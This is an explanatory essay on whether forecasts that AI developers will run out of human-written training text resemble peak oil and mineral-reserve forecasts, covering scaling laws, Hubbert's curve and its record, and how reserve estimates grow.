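# Peak oil and other resource-exhaustion forecasts as analogies for running out of AI training data

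## How training data came to be compared with oil

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that people wrote. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and since 2022 researchers have been forecasting that the public supply of human-written text will run out. Commentators often compare these forecasts with older ones about oil and metals. Some take the comparison as a warning that a limit is close. Others reply that the world did not run out of oil when forecasters predicted, and that the forecasts about text deserve no more trust.

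### Why developers want more text

Before a model can use a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the English average at about 0.8 words per token, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. Their paper, which the research group Epoch AI updated in 2024, is the exhaustion forecast that later writers usually cite. The paper measures data in tokens rather than words or file size because some languages put no spaces between words, and file size depends heavily on compression. Repeating the same text in training does not make the dataset larger. Our World in Data (2026) gives the example of someone who learns to tell birds apart from 100 photographs, where the dataset remains 100 photographs however often the learner looks at them.

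Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The model goes through a very large collection of text, predicting each next token. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right token slightly more likely. Developers can use trillions of tokens because nobody has to label the text. The model's loss measures how poor its predictions are on average.

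Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, tokens of training text, and compute (the total arithmetic in a training run). Doubling any one of them therefore cuts the loss by a fixed percentage, which was only about 5% for parameters and, by their fitted exponent, about 6% for text. These gains shrink if parameters grow without more text, or text without more parameters. Because the law is fitted to the range that people have tested, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model and not as a theorem.

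For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the Google laboratory DeepMind repeated the measurement with more than 400 models. They argued that the earlier result arose partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule of learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for every run, whatever its length, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it is. With schedules of the right length, three separate methods showed that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate.

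This revision did a lot to make text look scarce. Under the older exponent, a developer would have needed roughly a hundred billion times the compute to make good use of a thousand times more text. The newer exponent reduced that to a million times.

The third of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods fits a formula to the results, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. If D stops growing, the third term stays constant, and adding parameters reduces only the second.

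Training is compute-optimal when no other split of the same compute between parameters and text would give a lower loss. In practice that means about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The smaller model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60% for Gopher.

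Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If D is 20N, then C is about 0.3D², and D is about √(C/0.3). Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations gives 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount Chinchilla was trained on. The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the text needed would grow about 2.2-fold a year. The datasets developers used grew slightly faster, at about 2.4-fold a year in Villalobos and colleagues' sample from 2010 to 2024.

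The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the model sizes in the original study were ambiguous by as much as 15%, reran the analysis with each interpretation, and got about 20 every time. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

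Many developers also go far above the ratio on purpose, because a small model trained on more than the optimal amount of text is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as deliberately overtrained. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 exceeded the ratio nearly a hundredfold. The square-root rule can therefore understate how much text developers want.

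A data-exhaustion forecast projects how much text the largest training runs will use, estimates how much usable public text exists, and predicts when a single run would use all of it. Villalobos and colleagues expect this to happen between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

### Text as a fossil fuel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, gave the warning in its most quotable form at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver on 13 December 2024. He was there to accept an award for a 2014 paper, as The Express Tribune reported in *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He told the audience that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". According to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, a blog post about the talk,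 he called data "the fossil fuel of AI", something that was created somehow and that developers are now using. He concluded that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end". He also spoke of "peak data", which echoes the peak in oil production whose date the geologist M. King Hubbert had tried to predict.

Sutskever's conclusion was narrower than the comparison with oil might suggest, because he did not predict that AI would stop improving. He went straight on to what might come next: agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), synthetic data (training material that a model or program produces), and more computation when a model answers a question.

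Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The stock of human-written text is finite.
2. The stock hardly grows.
3. Developers' use of it grows fast.
4. So developers will reach a limit.

If both trends last, something that more than doubles every year will overtake something that grows by a few per cent, whatever their starting sizes. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the text on the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10% a year, which is far slower than doubling.

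It is less clear what sort of limit this would be. Burning a barrel of oil uses it up, but a developer who has trained on every page of the web still has every page. The Decoder, in *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*, pointed out that data files, unlike oil, can be copied, and suggested that Sutskever was worried about the knowledge in the files, which copying does not increase. That seems the fairest reading of him. It would mean that developers keep the data they have but can no longer add text in step with compute, so the third term of the loss formula stops shrinking. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Epoch AI forecast, made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that developers "can't really scale up" their models efficiently any more (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

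### Only the cheap data

Four months before Sutskever's talk, the historian Niall Ferguson and John-Clark Levin (2024) drew the opposite lesson from oil in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* Their essay in *Time* starts from the 2006 slogan "data is the new oil", coined by the British entrepreneur Clive Humby. People usually use it to mean that data is the essential resource of the age. Ferguson and Levin, following the futurist Ray Kurzweil, think the more useful comparison between oil and data is in cost, since both vary greatly in how hard they are to extract and refine.

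Some crude oil lies just under the surface, and some sits in shale, where producers need deep drilling and fracking to extract it. Before the 1973 embargo, oil was cheap and only the easy deposits were worth exploiting. Periods of high prices since then have given producers reason to go after the hard ones. Ferguson and Levin see the same range in data, from clean, labelled datasets that anyone can download to badly scanned handwriting, raw video, and records that are not on the public internet.

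Ferguson and Levin cite estimates that search engines cannot reach 96% to 99.8% of online data, and that around 90% of the holdings of the Smithsonian and the UK National Archives have yet to be digitised. Other information, such as the hand movements of surgeons, is not currently recorded at all. AI companies used the cheapest sources first because they had little revenue to justify paying for others. Now that the models are worth a great deal of money, Ferguson and Levin expect the companies to pay for the rest, and they point to the hundreds of millions of dollars that OpenAI had already spent on licences. They add that synthetic data may reduce the need for human data, as alternative energy is displacing fossil fuels.

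They concede to the sceptics that the industry is about to run out of *cheap* data, and they also expect the AI stock market bubble to burst. They claim only that a shortage of data won't be what stops AI.

Ferguson and Levin don't number their steps, but the argument needs these:

1. Past forecasts of resource scarcity mostly failed.
2. They failed for three reasons. Estimates of what known deposits would yield kept rising (reserve growth), higher prices made costlier deposits worth extracting (price response), and users switched to other materials (substitution).
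3. The same three mechanisms work for text.
4. So the forecasts that developers will run out of text will fail too.

Most of the essay is about price response. Its whole argument depends on the claim that past forecasts failed, but it makes that claim in only one sentence, at the end, about "generations" of peak oil predictions.

The large percentages are also weaker evidence of usable training data than they seem. Much of the material that search engines cannot reach is medical records, company databases and private storage, which the owners may not sell at any price, and a good deal of it isn't text. Ferguson and Levin call these sources "proven reserves". In the oil industry, a reserve is known oil that a company can extract at a profit with present methods and prices, and nobody has shown that most of the sources they list meet that standard.

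### Where the two arguments need testing

People still hold both views in 2026. In November the expert panel of AI100, a Stanford study that assesses the state of AI every five years, concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel expects developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, a list similar to Sutskever's.

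Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, comes closest to supporting the other view. It discusses the worry about "peak data" and finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. But it also describes companies doing roughly what Ferguson and Levin said they would. Amazon, for instance, signed a deal in May 2025 to train on articles from the *New York Times*. The report also describes gains from better use of existing text. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think, whose developers focused on removing duplicates and selecting good text, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

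The two conclusions are compatible. Cheap public text could stop growing fast enough, which would end pretraining as Sutskever knew it, while other sources keep AI improving, which is all that Ferguson and Levin's argument requires. Villalobos and colleagues hold both positions. They expect training on public human text to become unsustainable within a decade, and they think developers will probably have found alternatives by then. The disagreement is about whether those alternatives will be plentiful, good and affordable enough to replace public text.

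Nobody disputes that the stock of text is finite, but estimates of its size depend on what the forecaster counts as usable. The claim that the stock hardly grows needs checking against the text that people write every year, and against the spread of machine-written pages and of websites that block AI companies. The growth in use is well documented up to 2024, but it depends on growth in compute, which may slow. The argument from a finite stock also assumes that developers can get little more out of text they have already used.

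The argument from the history of oil needs more support. Whether scarcity forecasts "mostly failed" depends on which forecasts one counts and how one defines failure, since a forecast can get the date of a peak wrong and still be right that there will be one. The three mechanisms are real for oil and metals, but each depends on facts about drilling, mining or manufacture, so some may apply to text and others may not. Even if all three apply, the conclusion is still an inference from past cases, and its strength depends on how closely a shortage of text resembles them.

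## Peaks: what Hubbert's method assumes and how its forecasts fared

The phrase "peak data" recalls M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell who presented his forecast to a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) predicted that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970 and then decline. It peaked in 1970 and fell for 38 years, and many people took the method as proven. Then production rose again and passed the old record. How good the method looks depends on when it is judged and what is counted as oil.

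### The argument of 1956

Hubbert began with the growth of US crude oil production, which rose by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Production of a finite resource can't grow that fast for long. The US produced 100 million barrels in 1903, and ten more doublings would have brought production to 100 billion barrels a year. Growth this fast also makes the past a poor guide to how long a supply will last. Producers took 80 years, from 1859 to 1939, to extract the first half of all the oil the US had produced by 1955, and only 16 years to extract the second half.

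Hubbert projected the curve forward using two facts about any finite resource. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a graph of yearly production is the total amount ever produced, called the ultimate recovery. A forecaster who knows the ultimate recovery therefore knows how much area must lie under the rest of the curve. Both facts are close to truisms, and they allow many different shapes. Hubbert himself wrote that production would pass through "one or several maxima" before returning to zero.

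Hubbert's main assumptions are in his estimate of the area under the production curve, which represents all the oil that will ever be produced. He treated the supply as fixed. Geologically, this is a safe assumption, because the earth took 500 million years to accumulate its fossil fuels and will add almost nothing in the next few thousand. But he counted only oil "producible by methods now in use", and those methods recovered about a third of the oil underground, so his total also depended on 1950s engineering, which could change. He knew that recovery techniques were improving, but judged that they worked too slowly to affect the date of the peak over the next 10 or 15 years and would mostly make the later decline gentler.

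Hubbert estimated that the US would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total. He started from the 110 billion that Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, had estimated for the land area, raised it to 130 billion because recovery had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. Producers had already extracted 52.5 billion, which left 97.5 billion, enough for about 40 years at the 1955 rate of 2.42 billion barrels a year.

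Hubbert put the peak only about ten years away. The area under his production curve had to equal his estimated total of 150 billion barrels, and past production already accounted for about 50 billion. Output was still rising, but old fields go on producing at falling rates for decades, so the remaining 100 billion or so had to cover both further growth and a long decline. That left room for only a few more years of growth, and the curve peaked at about 1965. Hubbert then calculated that if his total was 50 billion barrels too low, an error as large as eight East Texas oil fields, the peak would move to about 1970.

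### From a drawing to an equation

Hubbert drew those curves by hand, as Deming (2023) notes in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. Only later did he fit them to an equation, the logistic, which his last long paper on the subject gave in 1982 in this form:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

In Hubbert's equation, P = kQ(1 − Q/U), P is production per year, Q is cumulative production so far, U is ultimate recovery, and k is the initial growth rate. While Q is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and production grows exponentially at the rate k. As Q rises, that term shrinks and holds production back. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* offers a plausible interpretation in which Q represents the size of the oil economy, including its wells, pipelines and customers, which drives production up. The term in brackets is the share of the oil still in the ground, which gets harder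 to extract as it dwindles. Production peaks at kU/4 when half the recoverable oil has been extracted (Q = U/2), then falls at the same pace as it rose.

The equation also explains why an extra 50 billion barrels made so little difference. Its solution is

Q = U/(1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

where t is the date and T is the date of the peak. Long before the peak, this is almost the same as Ue^(k(t − T)). Two curves with different values of U can share the same early history only if Ue^(−kT) is the same for both, so raising U from U₁ to U₂ delays the peak by ln(U₂/U₁)/k years. With k at 0.06, a typical value for oil, the delay is ln(200/150)/0.06, or 4.8 years. Hubbert's hand-drawn curves had moved by five. (Fixing both curves to the 52.5 billion barrels that producers had actually extracted by 1956 gives about seven.) Fifty billion barrels was more than twenty years of output at the 1955 rate, and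 it delayed the peak by about five years.

The logistic also let forecasters avoid the most awkward step, guessing U. Dividing both sides by Q gives P/Q = k(1 − Q/U), a straight line that reaches zero when Q equals U. A forecaster can plot P/Q against Q for past production, extend the line, and read off the ultimate recovery without any geology. According to *Oil & Gas Journal*'s *World peak oil production still years away* (2011), Hubbert disliked relying on other people's guesses and preferred to estimate the total from production data. In a 1962 monograph he fitted the logistic to US output from 1911 to 1961. *Oil & Gas Journal*'s *Hubbert's model* reports that he got an ultimate recovery of 170 billion barrels. His growth rate works out at about 0.069 and the peak at 1966. The article prints the rate as 0.687, which would put the peak in 1916.

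The equation does not explain why the two halves of the curve should match. Michael Lynch, a long-standing critic whom Deming quotes, says Hubbert admitted he had no explanation. Jon Claerbout and Francis Muir reached a similar view from the mathematics in *Hubbert math*, where they found that most applications, including Hubbert's, fit better with different rates for the climb and the decline.

The equation also omits demand and price. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal whose production closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve. Plenty of anthracite is still in the ground, but production fell because customers stopped wanting it. So a peak followed by a long decline, even one of exactly the predicted shape, does not show that a resource is running out.

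### Ohio and Illinois

Hubbert's own paper gave reason for caution about assuming a single peak. To show that production of a finite resource rises and falls, he presented the records of two old oil states. In one of them, Ohio, output climbed steeply from 1884, reached three closely spaced peaks in the 1890s, and then declined slowly for half a century.

Oil production in Illinois, by contrast, peaked twice. Glacial deposits cover nearly the whole state, so the first prospectors, from about 1905, had only a few exposed rocks to guide them. Within about five years they had found most of what that method could find, and production declined for a generation. In 1937 oil companies began to explore with the seismograph, which maps buried rock by recording how vibrations travel through it. Production rose quickly to a second peak in 1940, roughly four times as high as the first by Deming's account.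 Anyone who had fitted a curve to Illinois production in 1930 would have concluded that the state's oil was nearly exhausted.

Hubbert understood this. He expected Illinois to have a third production cycle, which would yield about as much oil as the state had produced until then. But he drew a single peak for the whole country, and Deming objects that Hubbert never justified treating the US like Ohio rather than Illinois.

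Hubbert's use of a single curve for the whole country can be partly defended. *Oil & Gas Journal*'s *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* explains that a single curve suits a region with many fields, and that the 48 contiguous states had gone through one continuous cycle of exploration. Discoveries there peaked in the late 1930s, and production peaked about three decades later. One lucky find matters less across many fields than it would in a single state, but a new technique that works in many fields at once would raise national production again, as the seismograph did in Illinois. Even Ohio produced more oil in 2019, over 27 million barrels, than at its peak in the 1890s.

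### The American record

US production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, compared with the 3 billion Hubbert had forecast for that year. He became famous for getting the date right, but it came from his higher case, which assumed that his estimate of 150 billion barrels was too low. His preferred estimate put the peak in 1965.

Output then fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, although new fields on Alaska's north slope raised it again between 1977 and 1986. Hubbert's defenders can fairly say that he had not included Alaska. But the decline was also much slower than he had forecast. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking*, calculates that by 2000 the US was producing 2.3 times as much oil as Hubbert had predicted.

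After 2008, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing (pumping in liquid at high pressure to crack the rock) opened up oil in shale and similar formations, and production passed its 1970 level in 2018. In *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports a record 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, or about 5 billion for the year, and forecasts slightly more for 2026. Cumulative production had reached 239 billion barrels by 2021, well above the higher of Hubbert's two totals.

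His forecast for natural gas was less accurate. He expected US production to peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970. The EIA puts output in 2025 at 39 trillion.

Deming concludes that these results falsify the theory, and he is right about the totals. Hubbert still maintained in 1967 that the US would never produce more than 200 billion barrels. Ten years earlier, his critic Richard Gonzalez had pointed out that the Department of the Interior considered 300 billion reasonable, and that even this might come to seem conservative. Deming also traces the error to Hubbert's politics. In the 1930s Hubbert had been a leading advocate of technocracy, a movement for government by engineers. His politics may help explain why he kept his view, but they don't affect whether it was correct.

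Deming goes too far, though, when he argues that a curve that may have several peaks has no predictive value. Someone planning refineries or imports in 1960 would have done well to believe Hubbert, since domestic production peaked within about a decade and then declined for most of the next four decades. Hubbert forecast production of the kinds of oil he counted reasonably well, but he wrongly assumed that the kinds to be counted would stay the same.

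### The world, and which oil to count

Hubbert had less evidence for his world forecast. He assumed that 1,250 billion barrels would ultimately be recovered, including 375 billion from the Middle East, a figure he called rough. Only a few years earlier, Weeks had estimated 155 billion for the same region. Hubbert also assumed that production would peak at 12.5 billion barrels a year, two and a half times its 1956 level, which put the peak around the year 2000.

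World output passed 12.5 billion barrels as early as 1966, according to *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, whose data include the liquids that come up with natural gas. In 1969 Hubbert revised his estimates and put ultimate recovery at up to 2,100 billion barrels. With that much oil, the peak again fell in 2000, but at 37.5 billion barrels a year. The two forecast peaks differ threefold in height but share a date, which shows that the date depends only weakly on the size of the supply when production is growing fast.

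The method was still inaccurate when fitted to more data. The same critique fits the logistic to world production up to 2016, and the best fit gives an ultimate recovery of about 1,920 billion barrels and a peak in 2001. But by 2016 the world had produced 1,423 billion barrels, and its proved reserves, the oil that engineers are at least 90% confident of recovering, stood at 1,707 billion. Together these come to 3,130 billion, over a trillion barrels more than the fitted curve predicts, even though the curve follows past production closely.

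In 1998, two veteran oil geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, revived the subject by predicting in *Scientific American* that world production of conventional oil would start to decline before 2010. They estimated that about 800 billion barrels had been produced and about 1,000 billion remained to be produced, so the halfway point was near. Laherrère later wrote in Resilience's *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"* that their strongest argument was the gap between published reserves and confidential industry figures that are "backdated". When a company raises its estimate for an old field, analysts who backdate credit the extra oil to the year the field was discovered. By that accounting, discoveries had been shrinking since the 1960s while official reserves kept rising.

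Others predicted their own dates for the peak, including Kenneth Deffeyes, another geologist, who chose Thanksgiving Day 2005. Smil replies that global crude production set new records in every later year but two, and that by 2018 it was nearly 14% higher than in 2005.

Defenders answer that this mixes up different kinds of oil. The International Energy Agency announced in 2010 that conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006 (Inman 2010, *Has the World Already Passed "Peak Oil"?*), and it expected output to stay on a plateau of 68 to 69 million barrels a day. S&P Global also dates the peak to 2006, at 70 million barrels a day. The economist Blair Fix, on his blog *Economics from the Top Down*, puts it in 2005 and says Hubbert got the date of the world peak about right but its height wrong by a factor of two.

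The IEA's 2025 report *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* puts conventional crude at just under 65% of all oil production in 2024, down from 85% in 2000. Natural gas liquids, shale oil and the heavy oil of Canada and Venezuela make up most of the rest. Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?* puts US production of crude of all kinds at 13.586 million barrels a day in 2025, or 15.8% of the world total, which implies a world total of about 86 million barrels a day.

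| What is counted | Million barrels a day | Billion barrels a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert's forecast peak for crude, about 2000 | 34 | 12.5 | Hubbert |
| Conventional crude at its peak, 2006 | 70 | 26 | S&P Global |
| Conventional crude, 2024 | about 63 | about 23 | calculated from IEA |
| All crude and condensate, 2025 | about 86 | about 31 | calculated from Rigzone |
| All oil, including natural gas liquids, 2024 | 98 | 36 | IEA |

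Agencies classify oil differently (condensate, a very light oil, counts as crude in some tables and as a gas liquid in others), so only the large differences between the rows are meaningful. Conventional crude production seems to have peaked in the mid-2000s, much as Campbell and Laherrère predicted. Eighteen years later it had fallen by about a tenth, which is closer to the IEA's plateau than to a decline that mirrors the earlier rise, while total oil production had kept growing.

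This is a better result for the 1998 forecast than its critics usually allow. Campbell and Laherrère knew about unconventional oil, but they thought the industry would struggle to find the time and money to expand it fast enough. They expected radical price increases and political tension after the peak. They were wrong that nothing would fill the gap in time, which was the conclusion people drew from the forecast and the part that mattered to anyone buying fuel.

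Some defences also credit Hubbert with more foresight than he had. Fix says that Hubbert knew about American shale oil, put it at around a trillion barrels, and left it out because nobody could extract it commercially. But Hubbert's estimate was for oil shale, mostly in Colorado, which contains kerogen, a solid that producers must heat to turn into oil. The oil now flowing in Texas and North Dakota is "tight oil", which fracturing releases. The IEA lists the two separately, and Hubbert had no category for tight oil.

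Fix then added 200 billion barrels of shale oil to Hubbert's US curve and got a second peak in about 2020, followed by a steep fall. He invited readers to check the prediction in 2030. US oil production set a new record in 2025, so the prediction is doing poorly so far.

### What survives of the theory

Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence who belongs to an association for the study of peak oil, offers a more careful defence in *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018). He concedes that the peak oil forecasters missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional sources, but still thinks they gave a valuable warning. He thinks people rejected it because it clashed with the belief that economies can always grow, and that the forecasters' record gave them no compelling reason to reject it. He also criticises his own side, some of whom prepared for the peak by stocking up on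 food, guns and ammunition.

Bardi's explanation of the rejection seems incomplete. The peak oil movement predicted a peak in total supply, and supply then grew for more than a decade, which gave people an ordinary reason to stop listening. But Bardi is right that depletion is real, and the best evidence for it comes from the oil fields themselves.

The IEA examined production records from around 15,000 oil and gas fields and found that once a conventional oil field has passed its peak, its output falls by 5.6% a year on average. The largest fields lose 2.7% a year and small ones more than 11.6%. Output falls because the expanding gas and inflowing water that push oil towards the well lose pressure as producers take oil out, and the wells bring up more and more water.

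About 80% of the world's oil now comes from fields past their peak. The IEA estimates that world production would fall by an average of 8% a year over the next decade if companies stopped investing altogether. Output from shale wells would fall by more than 35% in the first year. Nearly 90% of the money invested in oil and gas production since 2019 has gone into offsetting such declines. Conventional discoveries in the 2020s have averaged about a tenth of their yearly volume in the 1960s.

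Hubbert's model works well for a single field with a given technology, and reasonably well for a large region explored in one continuous effort. World production has kept rising because companies keep adding new fields, and new kinds of field, faster than the old ones decline. How long they can continue depends on investment and technology as much as geology, and the logistic curve has no term for investment or technology.

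### What could peak in the case of text

The physical causes of an oil peak don't apply to text. Oil fields lose pressure as they are drained, which slows extraction, but reading a web page doesn't use it up, and developers can copy the last page as quickly as the first. Text has no equivalent of oil's 5.6% annual decline unless one counts websites that block developers, and those losses come from withheld permission rather than depletion.

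The size of a training dataset behaves like Q, the running total in Hubbert's equation, because each new dataset can include all the text in the one before. Developers' talk of how much text a model "consumes" makes it seem more like production, P. When Q reaches U in an oil region, production is zero and customers get no more oil from it, but a dataset that reaches the whole usable stock of text stays at its largest size. Only the amount of text added each year falls, down to whatever people have newly written.

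That yearly addition does fit Hubbert's two facts. It starts at zero, and the area under its curve cannot exceed the stock plus any new writing. But there is no reason for it to peak at the halfway mark. Oil production in a region slows early because old fields are already declining while new ones start up, whereas AI developers can keep adding more text each year until hardly any is left. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Villalobos and colleagues measured, a dataset would contain only 42% of the stock one year before it contained all of it. More expensive sources would probably make the end less abrupt, but developers would not get the long decline that gave American oil producers decades to adjust.

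"Peak data" is therefore a misleading name for the reasonable claim that developers have used, or will soon have used, all the good public text. Villalobos and colleagues' forecast is one such claim. Because the claim involves no production curve, Hubbert's successes do not support it and the recovery of American oil production does not refute it.

To show that developers have used all the available text, a forecaster has to know how much text exists and what fraction of it they already have. Evidence that datasets had stopped growing would not be enough, because developers might have lost interest in adding text, as buyers lost interest in Pennsylvania's anthracite. They might also have found that careful selection works better than volume, or run short of computing power first.

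Hubbert's worst errors were in U, his estimate of the total recoverable oil. He counted what the methods of 1956 could extract, and the total grew when the methods changed. Anyone who estimates the stock of text makes a similar choice about what counts as usable.

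## Reserves and resources: why estimates of what remains keep growing

Geologists have standard terms for the choice Hubbert made about what to count. In 1976 the US Geological Survey (USGS) and the US Bureau of Mines agreed on a common system for classifying minerals, and the USGS still uses a revised version in its yearly statistics (USGS, 2026). The system sorts deposits by how sure geologists are that the material is there and by whether a company could extract it at a profit.

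A resource is any concentration of a material in or on the earth's crust that companies can extract economically now or might be able to one day. It includes deposits that geologists only suspect exist. A reserve is the part of a resource that geologists have sampled at points close enough together to assume that the ore continues between them, and that companies could extract profitably at the time of the estimate.

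| | Well sampled | Inferred from nearby samples | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable now | reserve | inferred reserve | undiscovered resource |
| Borderline | marginal reserve | inferred marginal reserve | undiscovered resource |
| Unprofitable now, but may not stay so | subeconomic resource | inferred subeconomic resource | undiscovered resource |

Everything in the table is a resource, but only the top left box is a reserve in the strict sense. Geologists leave out rock too poor to be worth mining under any likely conditions and call it "other occurrences". They label a deposit "restricted" if laws or regulations forbid extraction, however rich it is.

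Nobody can check an estimate of ultimate recovery, the U in Hubbert's equation, until extraction has ended. Past production plus reserves gives a rough minimum, if reserves are reported honestly.

A deposit's classification can change even when the deposit itself does not. More drilling can make geologists more certain of how much is there, and a higher price or a cheaper extraction method can make it profitable to extract.

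### Why reserves divided by production gives no date

Mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and world reserves stand at 980 million tonnes, according to the USGS summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). Dividing reserves by annual production gives about 43 years, which looks like a forecast that copper will run out in the late 2060s.

In *Oil*, Deming (2000) calls this sort of prediction a fallacy. He cites figures compiled by McCabe showing that US oil reserves always equaled 10 to 18 years of consumption from about 1915 to 1995. Someone who divided reserves by annual consumption in 1915 would have expected the oil to be gone by 1933 at the latest, and could have repeated the forecast with a later date every year for 80 years.

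The ratio stays so steady because proving a reserve costs money. A company has to drill many holes and work out the cost of extraction, and it gains little by doing this for ore it won't dig up for decades, so the ratio mostly reflects how far ahead companies plan. The USGS therefore describes reserves as a "working inventory", and McCabe compared them to food in a pantry that someone keeps restocking.

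It can also err in the other direction, because the same reserves run out sooner if production grows.

### Kern River, copper and Moroccan phosphate

Workers dug the first well at California's Kern River oil field in 1899. Estimates from around the Second World War put the field's remaining oil at 54 million barrels, according to *Kern River and Hydraulic Fracturing*, by the advocacy group Center for Industrial Progress. By 1986 producers had extracted about 740 million, almost 14 times as much.

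Kern River's oil is heavy, meaning thick and slow to flow. In the 1960s producers began to inject steam, which warms and thins the oil so that it runs more easily to the wells. *Kern River Field*, by Swartz, Knauer and colleagues at Chevron, reports that output rose from 19,000 barrels a day to more than 142,000 by the mid-1980s. At that rate the field would produce 54 million barrels in just over a year. Its total output passed two billion barrels in 2007, out of somewhat more than 3.5 billion originally in the ground. That is more than half, compared with the third that Hubbert took as normal in 1956.

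Kern River is an extreme case, though. Tennyson (2005), in *Growth History of Oil Reserves in Major California Oil Fields*, studied the state's 52 giant fields and found that only 12 kept growing well past the age at which most fields stop. Tennyson attributes most of the significant growth to recovery methods such as steam, and very little to finding more oil in or around the fields. Late growth seems to require a field that looked large soon after discovery and has geology suited to those methods. Offshore fields are less likely to grow, probably because engineers estimate their reserves from modern seismic surveys and well tests, which seldom give estimates that are too low. Part of reserve growth therefore comes from correcting poor early measurements, so reserves should grow less as first estimates improve.

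A few fields can still make a big difference to the total. In *Recent and Potential Growth of Known Recoverable Oil in California, U.S.A*, Tennyson reports that the state's past production and proved reserves together rose from 23.8 billion barrels in 1980 to 30.7 billion in 2004. Heating heavy oil accounted for more than 4 billion barrels of the increase. Oil & Gas Journal's *Revisions May Pace '89 Oil Reserves* reports that upward revisions to existing US fields totaled 2.7 billion barrels in 1988, almost five times the additions from new fields, new reservoirs and extensions.

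The USGS uses copper as its example. In 1970, world copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times that amount, yet reserves have grown to 980 million.

The estimates of resources were too low as well. In 1970 geologists put the world's copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 1.6 billion tonnes. Copper mined since then and present reserves add up to 1.69 billion, more than geologists thought existed. In its latest assessment, for 2015, the USGS estimated that identified deposits hold 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered ones another 3.5 billion. Geologists underestimated oil too. Deming notes that in 1920 the USGS put the world's recoverable oil at 60 billion barrels, and that by 1998 producers had extracted 800 billion.

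The estimate of copper resources tripled while the amount of copper in the earth's crust stayed the same. Geologists count a deposit as a resource only if they judge that mining it might one day be profitable, and that judgement changed as miners learned to work poorer ore. Reserve figures also depend on the definition used. Flanagan lists Australia's reserves at 100 million tonnes but notes in a footnote that only 27 million meet the reporting code that Australian mining companies follow. The difference is about three years of world output.

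Morocco's estimated reserves of phosphate rock, the raw material of phosphate fertiliser, seem to have grown mostly because of how reserves were defined. In 2010 the USGS put them at 5.7 billion tonnes, and the world's at 16 billion. Researchers had used figures like these to forecast that reserves would run out by the end of the century, or that production would peak within decades. Then the International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC) published a much higher estimate, and in 2011 the USGS raised its estimate for Morocco to 50 billion tonnes and for the world to 65 billion. *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2026) now gives a world total of 73 billion, almost 300 years of production at the current 250 million tonnes a year.

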